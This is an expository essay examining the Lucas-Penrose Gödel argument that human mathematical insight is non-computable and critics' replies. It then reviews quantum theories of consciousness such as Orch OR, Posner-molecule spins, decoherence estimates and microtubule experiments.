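1. Someone names a particular machine and claims that it equals a human mathematician.
2. The machine has finitely many kinds of operation, so we can write down a formal system that proves exactly the arithmetical statements the machine can produce as true.
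3. If that system is consistent, it can't prove its Gödel sentence, so the machine can't produce that sentence as true.
4. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that the sentence is true.
5. So the machine doesn't equal the mathematician, and the same goes for any other machine.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. Instructing the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, because the instruction is itself a finite rule, and Gödel's method applies to the machine that contains it. Turing remarked in 1950 that a person can beat one machine in this way but never all machines at once. Lucas replied that one at a time is enough, because anyone who says that the mind is a machine has to say which machine.

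In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) conceded that Turing's theorem is much easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but he chose Gödel's because he felt it gave him something more by raising the question of truth.

Lucas admitted in 1961 that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect and that the question they fail is trivial. A single failure would still refute the claim that AI could match people on *every* cognitive task. But his idea of a machine was narrow. If engineers built something so complicated that it answered the Gödel question correctly, he would say that they had created a mind that only looked like a machine. So his conclusion doesn't rule out an artefact that matches people.

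### Whether the mathematician knows the sentence is true

Step 4 is flawed because Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) works out what we should expect if a sound system F captured a person's reasoning. The person could prove the conditional but not that F is consistent, and so could not prove F's Gödel sentence. Nothing in ordinary experience conflicts with this.

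To do better than the machine, the mathematician has to know that the machine is consistent. Most mathematicians would say they know this about Peano Arithmetic. If we add Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom, though, the new system is consistent only if the conjecture is true, because any counterexample could be proved in the system by calculation and would contradict the axiom. If the conjecture is true, the system contains only truths and is consistent. Anyone who could see that this system's Gödel sentence is true would therefore have settled Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has done. A program that reproduced a mathematician's brain would be much more complicated than this system.

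Lucas defended the claim that people can know themselves to be consistent. Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system proves everything, whereas people refuse to assert just anything and withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it. He regarded human contradictions as malfunctions. This describes people reasonably well, but it shows only that they try to be consistent, and a program can also withdraw claims that contradict each other. Lucas himself mentions that people used the common-sense theory of sets without knowing it was contradictory.

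His other defence is that Gödel's second theorem prevents a machine, but not "a mind which is not a machine", from establishing its own consistency. This assumes that the human mind is not a machine, which is what he set out to prove.

In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), the philosopher C. H. Whiteley called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His counterexample was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can assert it without difficulty, but that hardly makes them a different kind of being. In *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), the roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar joke about the physicist Roger Penrose, the argument's most famous later defender. Penrose objected that such sentences are too much like "this sentence is false" to represent Gödel's reasoning. He is right that they aren't arithmetical. But if a program produced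 all of Lucas's mathematical assertions, Gödel's method would give an arithmetical sentence that Lucas couldn't consistently assert either.

### Which program a person runs

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas could show at most that if he is a machine, he can't know which machine he is. That would be a surprising limit on self-knowledge, but people already can't list the rules their neurons follow.

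Chalmers points out that trying to find out by scanning a brain wouldn't produce a contradiction, because a scan brings in information from outside. The system F could also learn from outside evidence that it is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules out only a proof of F's consistency from its own axioms and rules.

Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and replied to these objections. He argued that mathematicians don't follow obscure rules they can't understand, but break every proof into steps that anyone in the field can see to be correct. If an algorithm lay behind their judgements, he concluded, they could understand and trust it. They could then form its Gödel sentence and recognize it as true, although the algorithm could not prove it.

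The flaw is that the steps of a written proof can be obvious even if the brain process that recognises them as obvious is too complicated to understand. Similarly, people recognise faces at a glance without knowing how they do it.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose restated his conclusion more carefully, saying that mathematicians do not find out mathematical truths by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this, and it is close to what Gödel had said. It still allows for a sound algorithm that nobody could know to be sound, but Penrose spent much of the book arguing that this is far-fetched. In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) asked how natural selection could have produced an algorithm that deals correctly with questions beyond standard set theory, when answering such questions never helped our ancestors survive. He added that if engineers built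 the algorithm instead, they would know the procedures they had used.

Neither point is decisive, because selection may have favoured a general ability to learn and reason, with advanced mathematics as a by-product.

 

Someone can also know how a program was built without knowing whether all its statements are true. Engineers can print out every number in a neural network they trained and still be unable to tell from the printout whether its mathematical claims are all correct. Chalmers adds that Penrose pictures the algorithm as a tidy list of axioms and rules. A simulated brain could be converted into such a list, but the resulting "rules" might be as hard to assess as the brain.

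Koellner tested the argument under generous assumptions, supposing that the ideal mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, draws every consequence, is never wrong and knows what she knows. Gödel's either-or conclusion can then be proved rigorously. But the logicians Reinhardt and Carlson showed that these assumptions don't rule out that the mind is a machine.

### Mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and people make mistakes. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent. A machine that sometimes guesses, and is sometimes wrong, can assert its own Gödel sentence as readily as a person can.

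Penrose thinks this objection misses the point, because mathematicians can correct their errors and his argument concerns what they could see in principle. When one critic cited Alfred Kempe's failed proof that four colours are enough for any map, Penrose answered that other mathematicians found the error and that the successful proof of 1976 used Kempe's ideas. He also warned that calling mathematical reasoning fundamentally unsound would undermine all the science that depends on it. Chalmers also prefers not to rest his case on human error, since it would be odd if people's reasoning had to be unsound for them to recognise Gödel sentences.

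To match human performance, however, an AI need not equal the ideal mathematician. She has unlimited time and leaves no error uncorrected, so no human equals her either. Penrose asks how real mathematicians could even approach a non-computable ideal if they were computational themselves. Programs already approach such an ideal in the case of the halting problem, since no program can decide every case but one can settle more and more of them the longer it runs.

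The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a finite table could match any person's lifetime output. Penrose replied that the table would need exponentially more storage than the person has. He added that whoever filled it in would need the understanding it was supposed to replace, but neither point shows that people are non-computable.

### The argument from "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a cleverer argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect a program and see that it is sound. Let F be a formal system that captures every method of proof people could in principle use, and let "I am F" be shorthand for that claim. A mathematician then reasons like this:

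1. Suppose that I am F. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. I am supposing that the axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that it is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. Those are exactly the resources of F′.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

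Chalmers considers this argument much better than the earlier ones, but he finds its weakness in the claim that people know their own methods are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he shows that this claim leads to a contradiction even without assuming that the mind is a machine.

For any reasoner who can do arithmetic, draws simple logical consequences and knows what she believes, Gödel's method gives a sentence S that is true exactly if she doesn't believe S. If she believed S, she would notice that she believed it and also conclude that she didn't, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. She can work this out herself, so she knows that if her beliefs are consistent, she doesn't believe S, and S is therefore true. If she is also certain that her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that S is true. She then believes S, which makes her beliefs inconsistent. Since this happens whether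 or not she is a machine, the contradiction in Penrose's argument gives no reason to reject the assumption "I am F".

Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if the reasoner makes official assertions only about statements of the form "this program never halts". An oracle that judged every such statement correctly could privately believe that all its judgments are correct without contradiction, because S isn't a statement of that form and the oracle never has to judge it.

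Later logicians have examined whether the argument survives such restrictions. Shapiro's *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* found that it seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make its premises inconsistent. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) built a consistent theory in which truth and provability can apply to statements about truth and provability. Penrose's argument is invalid in that theory, which can neither prove nor refute that the mind is a machine. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* (2018) presents a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but concludes that it works only because of a pathological feature of that theory. So the "I am F" argument has not been shown to work from principles that people have independent reason to accept.

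### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

Some recent work uses Gödel's method to prove something more modest. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, show that an AI system can't have all three of the following properties:

- **Accurate:** it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that it is accurate.
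- **Human-level:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has a non-zero chance of solving that problem.

The proof adapts the one for the halting problem. In the simplest case, the system A judges whether programs always finish. The test program loops forever if A classifies it as always finishing, and otherwise stops at once. An accurate A therefore never classifies the program as always finishing, so the program stops. People who trust A can use this reasoning to prove that the program stops, but A can't give the correct answer.

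Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not claiming a gap between people and all AI systems. The human proof assumes that A is accurate and is worthless if A is not. A second AI system that made the same assumption could give the same proof. Their definition of "human-level" is also very strict, because a system fails it by missing one problem designed to defeat it, even if it outperforms people on everything else.

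### A claimed proof of consistency from within

The preprint *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) challenges the Lucas-Penrose argument. It surveys work, some of it published in a journal, claiming that Peano Arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Artemov doesn't dispute Gödel's second theorem, but argues that the sentence Gödel showed to be unprovable, "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1", is stronger than what mathematicians originally meant by consistency.

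His alternative replaces that single sentence with an infinite series of statements: 0 doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1, 1 doesn't, 2 doesn't, and so on. He describes a procedure that takes any number and writes a proof, in Peano Arithmetic, of the matching statement. If the number encodes a derivation, the procedure measures how complex the derivation's formulas are, uses a definition of truth that works up to that complexity, and checks that every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it can't be the last line. Peano Arithmetic can prove that this procedure always succeeds.

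Artemov discusses the awkward objection that a much simpler procedure also meets the formal requirement. This procedure checks whether a given number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the procedure writes out the calculation that shows this. If it does, the procedure uses the contradiction to derive whatever is needed. Peano Arithmetic can also prove that this procedure always succeeds, although the procedure gives no reason to believe that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Artemov answers that a genuine consistency proof must also come from a sound informal argument, and that logicians already rely on informal judgement when they decide which sentence expresses consistency.

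Even if Artemov is right about the meaning of consistency, his claim to have dismantled the Lucas-Penrose argument looks too strong. Lucas needs only one sentence that a machine can't prove and a person can see to be true. Artemov accepts that Gödel's sentence remains unprovable, so Lucas could keep using it. The older objection, that people have no special way of knowing that the sentence is true, is stronger.

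### Gödel's theorem and the universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, apply similar reasoning to all of physics. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system and argue that it must leave some truths about the universe unproved. Besides Gödel's theorem, they cite Alfred Tarski's result that such a system can't define truth for its own sentences, and Gregory Chaitin's result that it can't prove that any particular string of digits is more complex than a certain limit. They conclude that a full account of nature needs "non-algorithmic understanding", and therefore that no algorithm could simulate the universe.

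If this argument were right, it might apply to brains as well. But Redden replies that undecidable questions about a system don't stop a computer from simulating it, and this holds for brains too.

Khan's letter *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (2026), in the journal that published the original paper, calls the argument important. Against Professional Philosophy's *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026) accepts that undecidability is fundamental but objects that "non-algorithmic understanding" is only a name for whatever cannot be proved. Faizal and colleagues also face the same problem as Lucas. To show that understanding goes beyond every algorithm, they would need an example of someone understanding a truth that no algorithm could reach.

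### What would follow if the argument worked

If Lucas or Penrose were right, no digital computer, however fast, could match people on every cognitive task. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas's argument, if it succeeded, would also refute the influential theory that the human mind is a computer. Penrose thinks the brain obeys physical law, so he infers that physics must contain something non-computable, and he looks for it in quantum gravity. A machine that used the same physics might still match people.

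The proven gap could be tiny, though. No job requires recognising the Gödel sentences of enormous programs, so a computer that failed only at that could still do everything people actually do. Penrose expected a much larger gap, because he thought the non-computable ingredient was understanding in general. *Shadows of the Mind* includes a dialogue with a fictional robot that is a brilliant mathematician, but in 1996 he wrote that he didn't believe a computer-controlled robot could really talk so fluently and intelligently. He also predicted that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose most computers' lack of understanding.

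Language models now hold fluent conversations, and AI systems have produced new mathematics. This makes it harder to believe that mathematical insight depends on something no computer has. Penrose's defenders can answer that these systems learned from proofs written by people and so rely on human understanding. They can also point out that his central claim concerns everything people could prove in principle, so no finite number of machine successes could refute it.

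## Quantum processes proposed in the brain and how long they could last

Every chemical reaction in the brain depends on quantum mechanics, because the quantum behaviour of electrons determines which atoms bond and how proteins fold. This is undisputed, but it makes little difference to anyone simulating a brain. To model a neuron, for example, a neuroscientist can measure how quickly its sodium channels open at a given voltage and put that rate into an ordinary program, without working out what the electrons in the channel are doing.

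Researchers disagree about whether superposition or entanglement lasts long enough, and involves enough of the brain, to affect what a person thinks or does. Penrose's theory needs an effect of this kind because he thinks Gödel's theorem shows that human understanding isn't computable. Others who propose quantum processing in the brain suggest only that it gives neurons an unusual way to compute or coordinate.

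### Superposition, entanglement and decoherence

The physicist Max Tegmark explains the basic ideas in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999) using a tiny solid grain in a jar of water. He supposes that the grain starts in a *superposition* of two places a centimetre apart. This is a single state that combines both places, which is different from the grain being in one unknown place. The two parts of the state can interfere like overlapping waves, making some outcomes more likely and cancelling others. Quantum computers rely on this interference.

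When a water molecule arrives, it bounces off the grain if the grain is here and flies straight on if the grain is there. The result is a joint state that combines "grain here, molecule deflected" with "grain there, molecule undisturbed". The grain and the molecule are then *entangled*, which means that neither has a complete quantum state of its own. The molecule goes on to hit other molecules, and soon the motion of much of the water depends on where the grain was. Seeing the grain interfere with itself would then require reversing all those collisions. This loss of observable interference is called *decoherence*, and after it the grain behaves as if it were in one place or the other, with some probability for each.

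A single collision with a molecule is enough to destroy a grain's superposition, because the molecule carries away nearly all the information about the grain's position, though only a tiny fraction of its momentum. A heavy object therefore loses its superposition long before friction slows it down. Tegmark suspects that some claims about well-isolated parts of the brain are based on confusing the time it takes to lose superposition with the time it takes friction to act. A pulse could travel along a protein with almost no friction and still decohere almost immediately.

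### Why Penrose looked to collapse

A quantum computer in the head would be no use to Penrose by itself, because an ordinary computer could still simulate it, however slowly.

The Schrödinger equation, which describes how an isolated quantum system changes, doesn't obviously explain why a measurement has one result. A detector finds an object in one place, never in a superposition of two places. Textbooks say the superposition "collapses" at random into one of its parts, but physicists disagree about whether anything really collapses. Tegmark thinks decoherence removes the need for collapse, and he notes that no experiment has shown that the equation needs changing. Penrose thinks collapse is a real physical event that physics can't yet correctly explain, which allowed him to propose that it involves a non-computable process.

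His proposal is called *objective reduction*. In Einstein's theory of gravity, mass curves spacetime, so a mass in two places at once would produce two different curvatures at once. Penrose argues that such a state is unstable and collapses by itself after a time of about

t = ħ / E<sub>G</sub>

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E<sub>G</sub> is the gravitational energy it would take to pull the two copies of the mass apart. More mass means a faster collapse. By this formula, an electron could stay in superposition for longer than the age of the universe, while a water droplet two thousandths of a millimetre across would collapse in roughly a tenth of a second.

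The formula gives the time of the collapse but not its result. For Penrose's purposes, the result can't simply be random, because a computer can have a source of randomness too. It has to follow some rule that no program can carry out, and nobody has written down such a rule. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) points out that the theory depends on this postulate, since Penrose attributes consciousness to the collapse and not to the quantum computation before it. *Quantum physics meets biology* (2009) notes that objective collapse is only one of many explanations of why large objects don't look quantum.

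### Orchestrated objective reduction

Penrose still needed a part of the brain where superpositions could grow large enough to collapse in this way. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggested microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Hameroff recalls in *Orch OR* that when he read *The Emperor's New Mind*, he realised Penrose needed a quantum computer that could influence neurons. Penrose and Hameroff published their theory of *orchestrated objective reduction*, or Orch OR, in the mid-1990s.

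A microtubule is about 25 nanometres wide, and its wall consists of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. In the original theory, each tubulin can take either of two shapes, depending on how electrons behave in a pocket inside the protein. A tubulin could therefore act as a quantum bit, in a superposition of both shapes, and compute by interacting with its neighbours. *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, an early paper on the theory, describes a superposition shared by many tubulins that grows for up to 500 milliseconds until it reaches Penrose's threshold. It then collapses, leaving each tubulin in a definite shape. Penrose and Hameroff propose that the collapse is a moment of conscious experience and that the resulting shapes influence when neurons fire.

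The formula for t determines how many tubulins have to take part. In their critical review *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Ma and Wang (2026) describe a version in which t is 25 milliseconds, the period of a 40-hertz brain rhythm often linked to consciousness. This gives an E<sub>G</sub> of about 4 × 10<sup>-33</sup> joules, a trillionth of the typical heat energy of one molecule. Reaching this total takes about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> tubulins, the number in a few thousand neurons.

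That count depends on how far the mass separates. Hameroff and Penrose considered a protein partly separated from itself, atomic nuclei completely separated from themselves, and individual protons and neutrons completely separated from themselves. They adopted the second case, in which each nucleus moves by about its own width. This separation takes the most energy and so gives the fastest collapse.

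Hameroff and Penrose's 2014 version of the theory, in *Consciousness in the universe*, allows much faster collapses. If t is 10<sup>-7</sup> seconds, about 10<sup>15</sup> tubulins have to take part, or one in every ten thousand in the brain, and there could be ten million collapses a second. Since perception takes hundreds of milliseconds, they suggest that slower brain rhythms are beats between fast oscillations. For example, oscillations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 hertz would drift in and out of step 40 times a second.

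This reduces the required time by a factor of 250,000 but requires about 50,000 times as many tubulins. The change may not help, because a larger joint superposition generally decoheres sooner. The surroundings can destroy it by interacting with any one of its parts.

### Nuclear spins in Posner molecules

The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed in 2015 that the brain might store quantum information in the nuclei of phosphorus atoms. These nuclei have a property called spin, which makes them behave like tiny magnets. A spin can be in a superposition of pointing up and pointing down.

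Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, explain why phosphorus is a good choice. Its nucleus has spin ½, the smallest value above zero. Nuclei with larger spins respond to electric fields, which fluctuate strongly in a cell, but a spin-½ nucleus is mainly sensitive to much weaker magnetic disturbances. Unlike the grain in water, whose position affects the paths of water molecules, a phosphorus nucleus has the same charge in the same place whichever way its spin points. A passing ion therefore carries away almost no information about the spin.

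Fisher's mechanism has several steps:

1. Cells break down ATP, their main fuel, and release pyrophosphate, which is two phosphate groups joined together.
2. An enzyme splits the pyrophosphate and leaves the spins of its two phosphorus nuclei entangled.
3. The phosphates combine with calcium to form *Posner molecules*, clusters that each contain six phosphates. This keeps hydrogen nuclei, which have spins of their own, from attaching to the phosphates.
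4. Posner molecules with entangled spins end up in different neurons.
5. The spins affect whether Posner molecules in a neuron bind to each other, and the binding affects whether the neuron fires. Because the spins are entangled, the firing of separate neurons becomes correlated.

The main weakness of this mechanism is that every step in a long chain has to work. It fails if the enzyme doesn't entangle the spins, if the clusters fall apart on the way, or if binding hardly depends on spin. The isolation that protects the spins also makes it harder for anything in the cell to respond to them, which the mechanism requires.

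Gassab and colleagues modelled one small part of the mechanism. Their model had two entangled spins, each representing a phosphorus nucleus and surrounded by spins representing oxygen atoms. Only the surrounding spins interacted directly with the warm environment. Of the arrangements they tried, entanglement lasted longest with four surrounding spins that all interacted with each other, which resembles the tetrahedral shape of phosphate. They call this a toy model, and it is a poor guide to how long entanglement would last in a real phosphate, because nearly all natural oxygen nuclei have no spin.

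### Tegmark's calculation

Tegmark set out to calculate how long superpositions in the brain would last. He began with a neuron that is in a superposition of firing and not firing. At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. When it fires, sodium ions rush in and raise the inside to about 30 millivolts positive. The number of ions that cross is roughly

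N = πdLf ε<sub>0</sub>ΔU / (qh)

Here d and L are the diameter and length of the neuron's output fibre, f is the fraction of its surface without insulation, ΔU is the change in voltage, q is the charge of one ion, h is the thickness of the membrane and ε<sub>0</sub> is a constant of electromagnetism. Tegmark assumed a fibre 10 centimetres long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide, with a thousandth of its surface uninsulated and a membrane 8 nanometres thick. These values give about a million ions. In the superposition, each of these ions is both inside and outside the cell.

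He then asked how soon the surroundings would destroy that state. A collision can reveal an ion's position down to about the quantum wavelength of the particle that hits it. For ions and water molecules at body temperature, that is 0.03 nanometres, hundreds of times smaller than the thickness of the membrane. One collision is therefore enough to show which side an ion is on. Each ion has a collision about every 10<sup>-14</sup> seconds, and a collision with any of the million ions will do, so the superposition lasts

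τ ≈ 10<sup>-14</sup> s / 10<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>-20</sup> s

Collisions with other ions and collisions with water molecules each give about this figure. Electrical forces from ions that don't collide, acting alone, would take about 10<sup>-19</sup> seconds.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a "kink", a travelling reversal in the direction of the tube's electrical polarisation. He assumed it involved about a thousand units of charge and was in a superposition of positions at least one microtubule's width apart. Supporters of quantum effects in microtubules had argued that the water nearby is unusually ordered, so he left out collisions with water and counted only the electrical effect of the nearest ion. He calculated that the superposition would last 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds.

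Tegmark estimates that even if only a single ion crossed a neuron's membrane, the superposition would last about 10<sup>-14</sup> seconds. Neural activity takes about 10<sup>-3</sup> to 10<sup>-1</sup> seconds, at least ten billion times longer. His approximations are crude, but the gap for firing neurons is far too big for that to matter.

He also argued that consciousness couldn't be quantum even if some hidden part of the brain stayed coherent, because that part would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. This argument doesn't rule out useful quantum computation. A laboratory quantum computer also loses its superposition when someone reads out the answer, but only after the computation is finished. A quantum process in the brain would need similar isolation until it finished.

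### The reply from defenders of Orch OR

Hameroff and the physicists Hagan and Tuszyński replied to Tegmark in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*. They agreed that a neuron is unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but said that Orch OR doesn't need this. Their main objection was that Tegmark had analysed the wrong microtubule model. Orch OR proposes a superposition of tubulin shapes, not of a kink's position, so they recalculated the decoherence time on that basis.

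| | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | The position of a kink | The shape of a tubulin |
| Distance between the two versions | 24 nanometres or more | A few millionths of a nanometre |
| Electrical source | About 940 units of net charge | The dipole moment of a tubulin |
| Distance to the nearest ion | About 26 nanometres | About 14 nanometres |
| Weakening of electric forces by the surroundings | None | Tenfold |
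| Decoherence time | 10<sup>-13</sup> s | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> s |

A *dipole* has positive charge at one end and negative charge at the other, so its effects largely cancel at a distance. Hagan and colleagues argued that this describes tubulin better, because ions in the cell fluid gather around the protein's charges and screen them within about a nanometre. Water also weakens electric forces by a factor of up to 80, though they assumed a more cautious factor of 10. Placing the nearest ion closer to the tubulin shortens the decoherence time, but the other changes lengthen it by more.

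They then considered ways to protect the superposition. Much of the water near a microtubule may be ordered, and the protein actin can form a gel around bundles of microtubules. If the gel kept disturbances hundreds of nanometres away, the decoherence time would rise to between 10<sup>-2</sup> and 10<sup>-1</sup> seconds, about what the original 25-millisecond version needs. The gel would liquefy between computations so that the microtubules could exchange signals with the rest of the cell. They also suggested that a steady supply of energy could maintain coherence, as it does in a laser. But coherence in a laser means that the light waves stay in step, which is much easier to maintain than a superposition of two arrangements of matter.

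Ma and Wang's account of this exchange gives the corrected time as 10<sup>-16</sup> seconds, but that isn't the result in Hagan and colleagues' paper.

Tegmark did analyse a different model, so his figure of 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds doesn't refute Orch OR directly, but the revised figure also has serious problems. Most of the increase comes from placing the two versions of the tubulin about ten million times closer together than in Tegmark's calculation. That distance, a few millionths of a nanometre, is about a hundred-thousandth of the width of an atom, and heat constantly moves atoms much further. It's hard to see how so small a difference could amount to two shapes of a protein or affect whether a neuron fires. If the shapes differ by more, the superposition should decohere faster.

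The tubulin's two states may also have different dipoles, as in the model Tegmark described. A nearby ion would respond to that difference even if no nucleus moved noticeably. The revised formula ignores this effect because it treats the superposition as one unchanging dipole in two slightly different positions. It also uses the dipole of a single tubulin, but Orch OR requires billions of tubulins to share a superposition, and such a superposition should be much more fragile than one in a single tubulin.

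Hagan and colleagues raised two objections to Tegmark's formula itself. First, his derivation assumes that decoherence happens before anything else has time to change, and the longer decoherence times they calculated violate that assumption. This is a good reason to distrust the formula at such times, but their own estimates use a modified version of it. Second, under the formula, decoherence gets faster as the temperature falls towards absolute zero, the opposite of what experiments find. The formula therefore isn't a general law. But near absolute zero, water is ice and ions can't move around freely, so the formula could fail there and still be roughly right at 37 °C.

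The reply therefore leaves the lifetime of Orch OR's superpositions uncertain, but it doesn't give much reason to think that they last for milliseconds.

### Objections from chemistry and biology

Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues objected to the theory on chemical grounds in a 2009 paper whose title calls it "not biologically feasible". To act as a quantum bit, tubulin would have to switch quickly and coherently between two shapes. Citing experiments on how microtubules assemble and move, they argued that tubulin lacks the properties this requires. If they are right, the dispute over decoherence times hardly matters for the original theory, because tubulin has no suitable pair of states to put in superposition.

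Gassab and colleagues explain that more recent versions of Orch OR emphasise superpositions of electric dipoles in tubulin, which depend on how its electrons are arranged, instead of superpositions of the protein's shape. This avoids the objection about changing shape, but electrons have so little mass that rearranging them contributes almost nothing to E<sub>G</sub> unless the nuclei move as well. Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013) also rejected the revised theory in a comment on Hameroff and Penrose's review.

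*Quantum physics meets biology* makes a simpler objection, that cells throughout the body, including liver cells, have microtubules. Defenders can point to differences in how the microtubules are arranged. According to Ma and Wang, Hameroff and Penrose rely on neighbouring microtubules that run in opposite directions, a pattern found only in the cell bodies and input branches of neurons. This would explain why microtubules in the liver don't produce consciousness, but only if the pattern produces the beats the theory needs.

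### What decoherence leaves behind

Pusuluk (2026) argues in *The physical basis of information flow in neural matter* that brief quantum effects could matter, even without long-lasting superpositions, because of the ordinary correlations they leave behind. According to Sutter's *New Quantum Brain Theory Suggests Neurons May Hide Invisible Information*, Pusuluk accepts Tegmark's conclusion that coherence in the brain disappears very quickly.

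Suppose that a proton can occupy either of two sites, A and B, or that both sites can be full or empty at once, and that each is full half the time. If the sites are independent, both are full a quarter of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, they are both full half the time and both empty the other half. An instrument that looks at only one site can't detect the difference. Writing 1 for full and 0 for empty, Pusuluk describes an entangled version of the correlated pair with an expression that, in this case, becomes

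ρ = ½|00⟩⟨00| + ½|11⟩⟨11| + μ|00⟩⟨11| + μ*|11⟩⟨00|

The first two terms give the probabilities that both sites are empty or both are full. The terms with μ and its complex conjugate μ* make the state a quantum superposition rather than just a pair of possibilities. Decoherence reduces μ to zero but doesn't change the first two terms, so the sites remain correlated. The correlation can last until heat moves the protons independently.

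Pusuluk thinks such leftover correlations could affect chemistry. He cites his earlier model of an enzyme, in which hydrogen bonds briefly became entangled while the enzyme changed shape. In that model, conditions most favoured the reaction when the quantum correlations had already turned into classical ones. He suggests that something similar could happen in the hydrogen bonds and ion channels of neurons. Two neurons with the same voltage, temperature and balance of ions might then take different times to recover after firing, because of correlations that don't show up in any of those measurements.

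He calls this a testable scenario rather than an established mechanism, and admits that he doesn't yet have a complete model of the ion channels. Sutter notes that the preprint contains no experimental data and hasn't been peer-reviewed.

Differences in recovery time alone wouldn't be good evidence for the idea. Standard models of neurons predict that two cells at the same voltage can recover at different speeds, because different numbers of their channels may be temporarily shut. Ordinary chemistry can also produce correlations between molecules without entanglement. An experiment would have to rule out the usual differences between channels and then show that the remaining correlations began as quantum ones.

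## Experiments on quantum effects in the brain, and what they would mean for machines

Experimenters have looked for quantum effects in purified proteins, in animals and in people in brain scanners. Most of this work concerns microtubules, and people who cite it often treat three separate claims as one: that microtubules matter for anaesthesia, that they show quantum effects when they absorb light, and that they carry out quantum computations. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, for instance, treats microtubules as the likely main target of inhaled anaesthetics and notes that the predicted binding sites overlap with the parts of the protein that pass on light energy. But each claim could be true without the others. Microtubules carry supplies around the neuron, so a drug that disturbs them could affect anaesthesia without any special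 quantum effect. A protein can also have unusual optical properties that the cell never uses.

### Energy migration

Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and emits light at a longer wavelength a few nanoseconds later. Before then, it may pass the energy to a neighbouring amino acid. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Penrose and Hameroff, measured how far the energy travels. They assembled microtubules from pig-brain tubulin, some of which carried a dye that takes energy from excited tryptophans. More dye made the tryptophans' glow fade sooner. From the size of this effect, the team calculated that energy travels about 6.6 nanometres in a microtubule and 4 nanometres in loose tubulin.

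A computer model in which energy hops from one amino acid to the next predicted that the energy would travel only about 1.5 nanometres. Ma and Wang think the longer distance measured in the experiment suggests quantum-coherent motion, in which the energy spreads over several molecules at once like a wave. Kalra and colleagues mention shared excitations as one possibility, but also suggest that the standard theory treats each amino acid as a point, which is inaccurate when two of them nearly touch, and that the surrounding protein changes the electric forces between them. Ordinary hopping with better estimates of those forces might therefore explain the result. Kalra and colleagues also consider their measured distance reliable only to an order of magnitude.

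Ma and Wang cite this line of work as evidence that a quantum state in a microtubule can last 10<sup>-8</sup> seconds. But the experiment measured how long the excitation survived. Energy that hops at random between tryptophans could survive just as long without ever being in a superposition of locations.

The team then added anaesthetics. Etomidate reduced the distance to 5.6 nanometres and isoflurane to 5.8. Defenders of Orch OR often cite this result, because the theory implies that anaesthetics work by disturbing quantum processes in microtubules. However, picrotoxin, which causes convulsions, also reduced the transfer of energy to the dye, so the effect doesn't seem specific to drugs that remove consciousness. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the anaesthetics simply alter the electrical surroundings of the amino acids.

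The distance is also very short for Orch OR. The energy travels less than the length of one pair of joined tubulins, which is about 8 nanometres, whereas the 2014 version of the theory needs around 10<sup>15</sup> tubulins to share a superposition. Kalra and colleagues thought it unlikely that living things use this ability to carry light energy.

### Ultraviolet superradiance

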